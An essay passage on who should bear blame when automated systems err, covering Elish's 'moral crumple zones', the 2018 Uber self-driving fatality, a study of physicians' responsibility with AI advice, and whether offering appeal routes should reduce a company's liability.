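*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that people who nominally supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they could hardly control. The title compares these people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the system's reputation. Elish discusses the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

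The first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, also supports her argument. Uber's test car failed to identify a woman crossing the road, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never needs help, which people do badly.

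An appeal reviewer could end up in the same position. If a company allows five minutes per file and hides the system's known weaknesses, the reviewer's signature protects the company more than the patient. The doctors who reportedly signed Cigna's denials in batches are an extreme example. But the patients in that case sued Cigna, and those in *Lokken* sued UnitedHealth. Claimants want a defendant who can pay, and an employer is usually liable for its staff. Elish's argument is therefore weaker for compensation than for professional blame. A malpractice payment made on behalf of a named American doctor is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before hiring, and the doctor, unlike the company, can lose a medical licence.

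The opposing view is that a named reviewer takes more care because she has to answer for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested something close to this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the answer. Physicians told they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though the drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% right.

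The experiment suggests that a general statement of responsibility does little and that a well-timed prompt may do more. But it had only 24 physicians per group, and none of them risked a real lawsuit. Physicians who received prompts also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have done better by accepting good advice rather than by catching bad advice, which is the harder part of an appeal reviewer's job.

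Naming a reviewer is fair if she has the time, evidence and authority to reach a different result. If she doesn't, her employer should bear the blame. The records that Colorado's August draft would require, including the reviewer's training and the evidence available, could help a court decide whether she or her employer was at fault.

### Whether an appeal route should reduce a firm's liability

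Companies might offer more appeals if doing so reduced their liability, and American employment law has a precedent for this. Since two Supreme Court rulings in 1998, an employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct such behaviour and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. The rule encouraged employers to set up procedures, but critics say many of these exist mainly to help employers defend themselves in court.

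The same defense would work badly for diagnosis. In the example of 1,000 users, the app falsely reassured two ill people, and on average only 0.3 of them appealed. A company that escaped liability for everyone who didn't appeal would avoid paying for about 85% of its missed illnesses. It would also have less reason to improve the app or write a more cautious message. Those patients acted reasonably, because the company had told them they were well.

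If a customer knows that her coat never arrived and ignores the shop's quick, free appeal process, the shop should still refund the $60. But it has a good argument against paying for losses that a prompt refund would have prevented, such as a bank charge. The law in many countries already limits compensation for losses the claimant could reasonably have avoided, so companies that offer appeals need no special protection here.

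A good appeal route reduces a company's liability even if the law gives no protection for offering one, because an error corrected in time does less harm. In Colorado, for example, complying with the state's act is not a defense to claims under other laws. Courts can still treat a well-run review as evidence that the company took reasonable care.

Companies deserve some protection when they correct a mistake. An Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot's error in an email, which Moffatt then used as evidence. If every reversal could serve as an admission of negligence, lawyers would advise reviewers to reverse fewer decisions and explain less. American federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Under a similar rule for reversals on appeal, the reviewer could tell the woman with the mole that the app was wrong, and she could still use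 other evidence to prove negligence.
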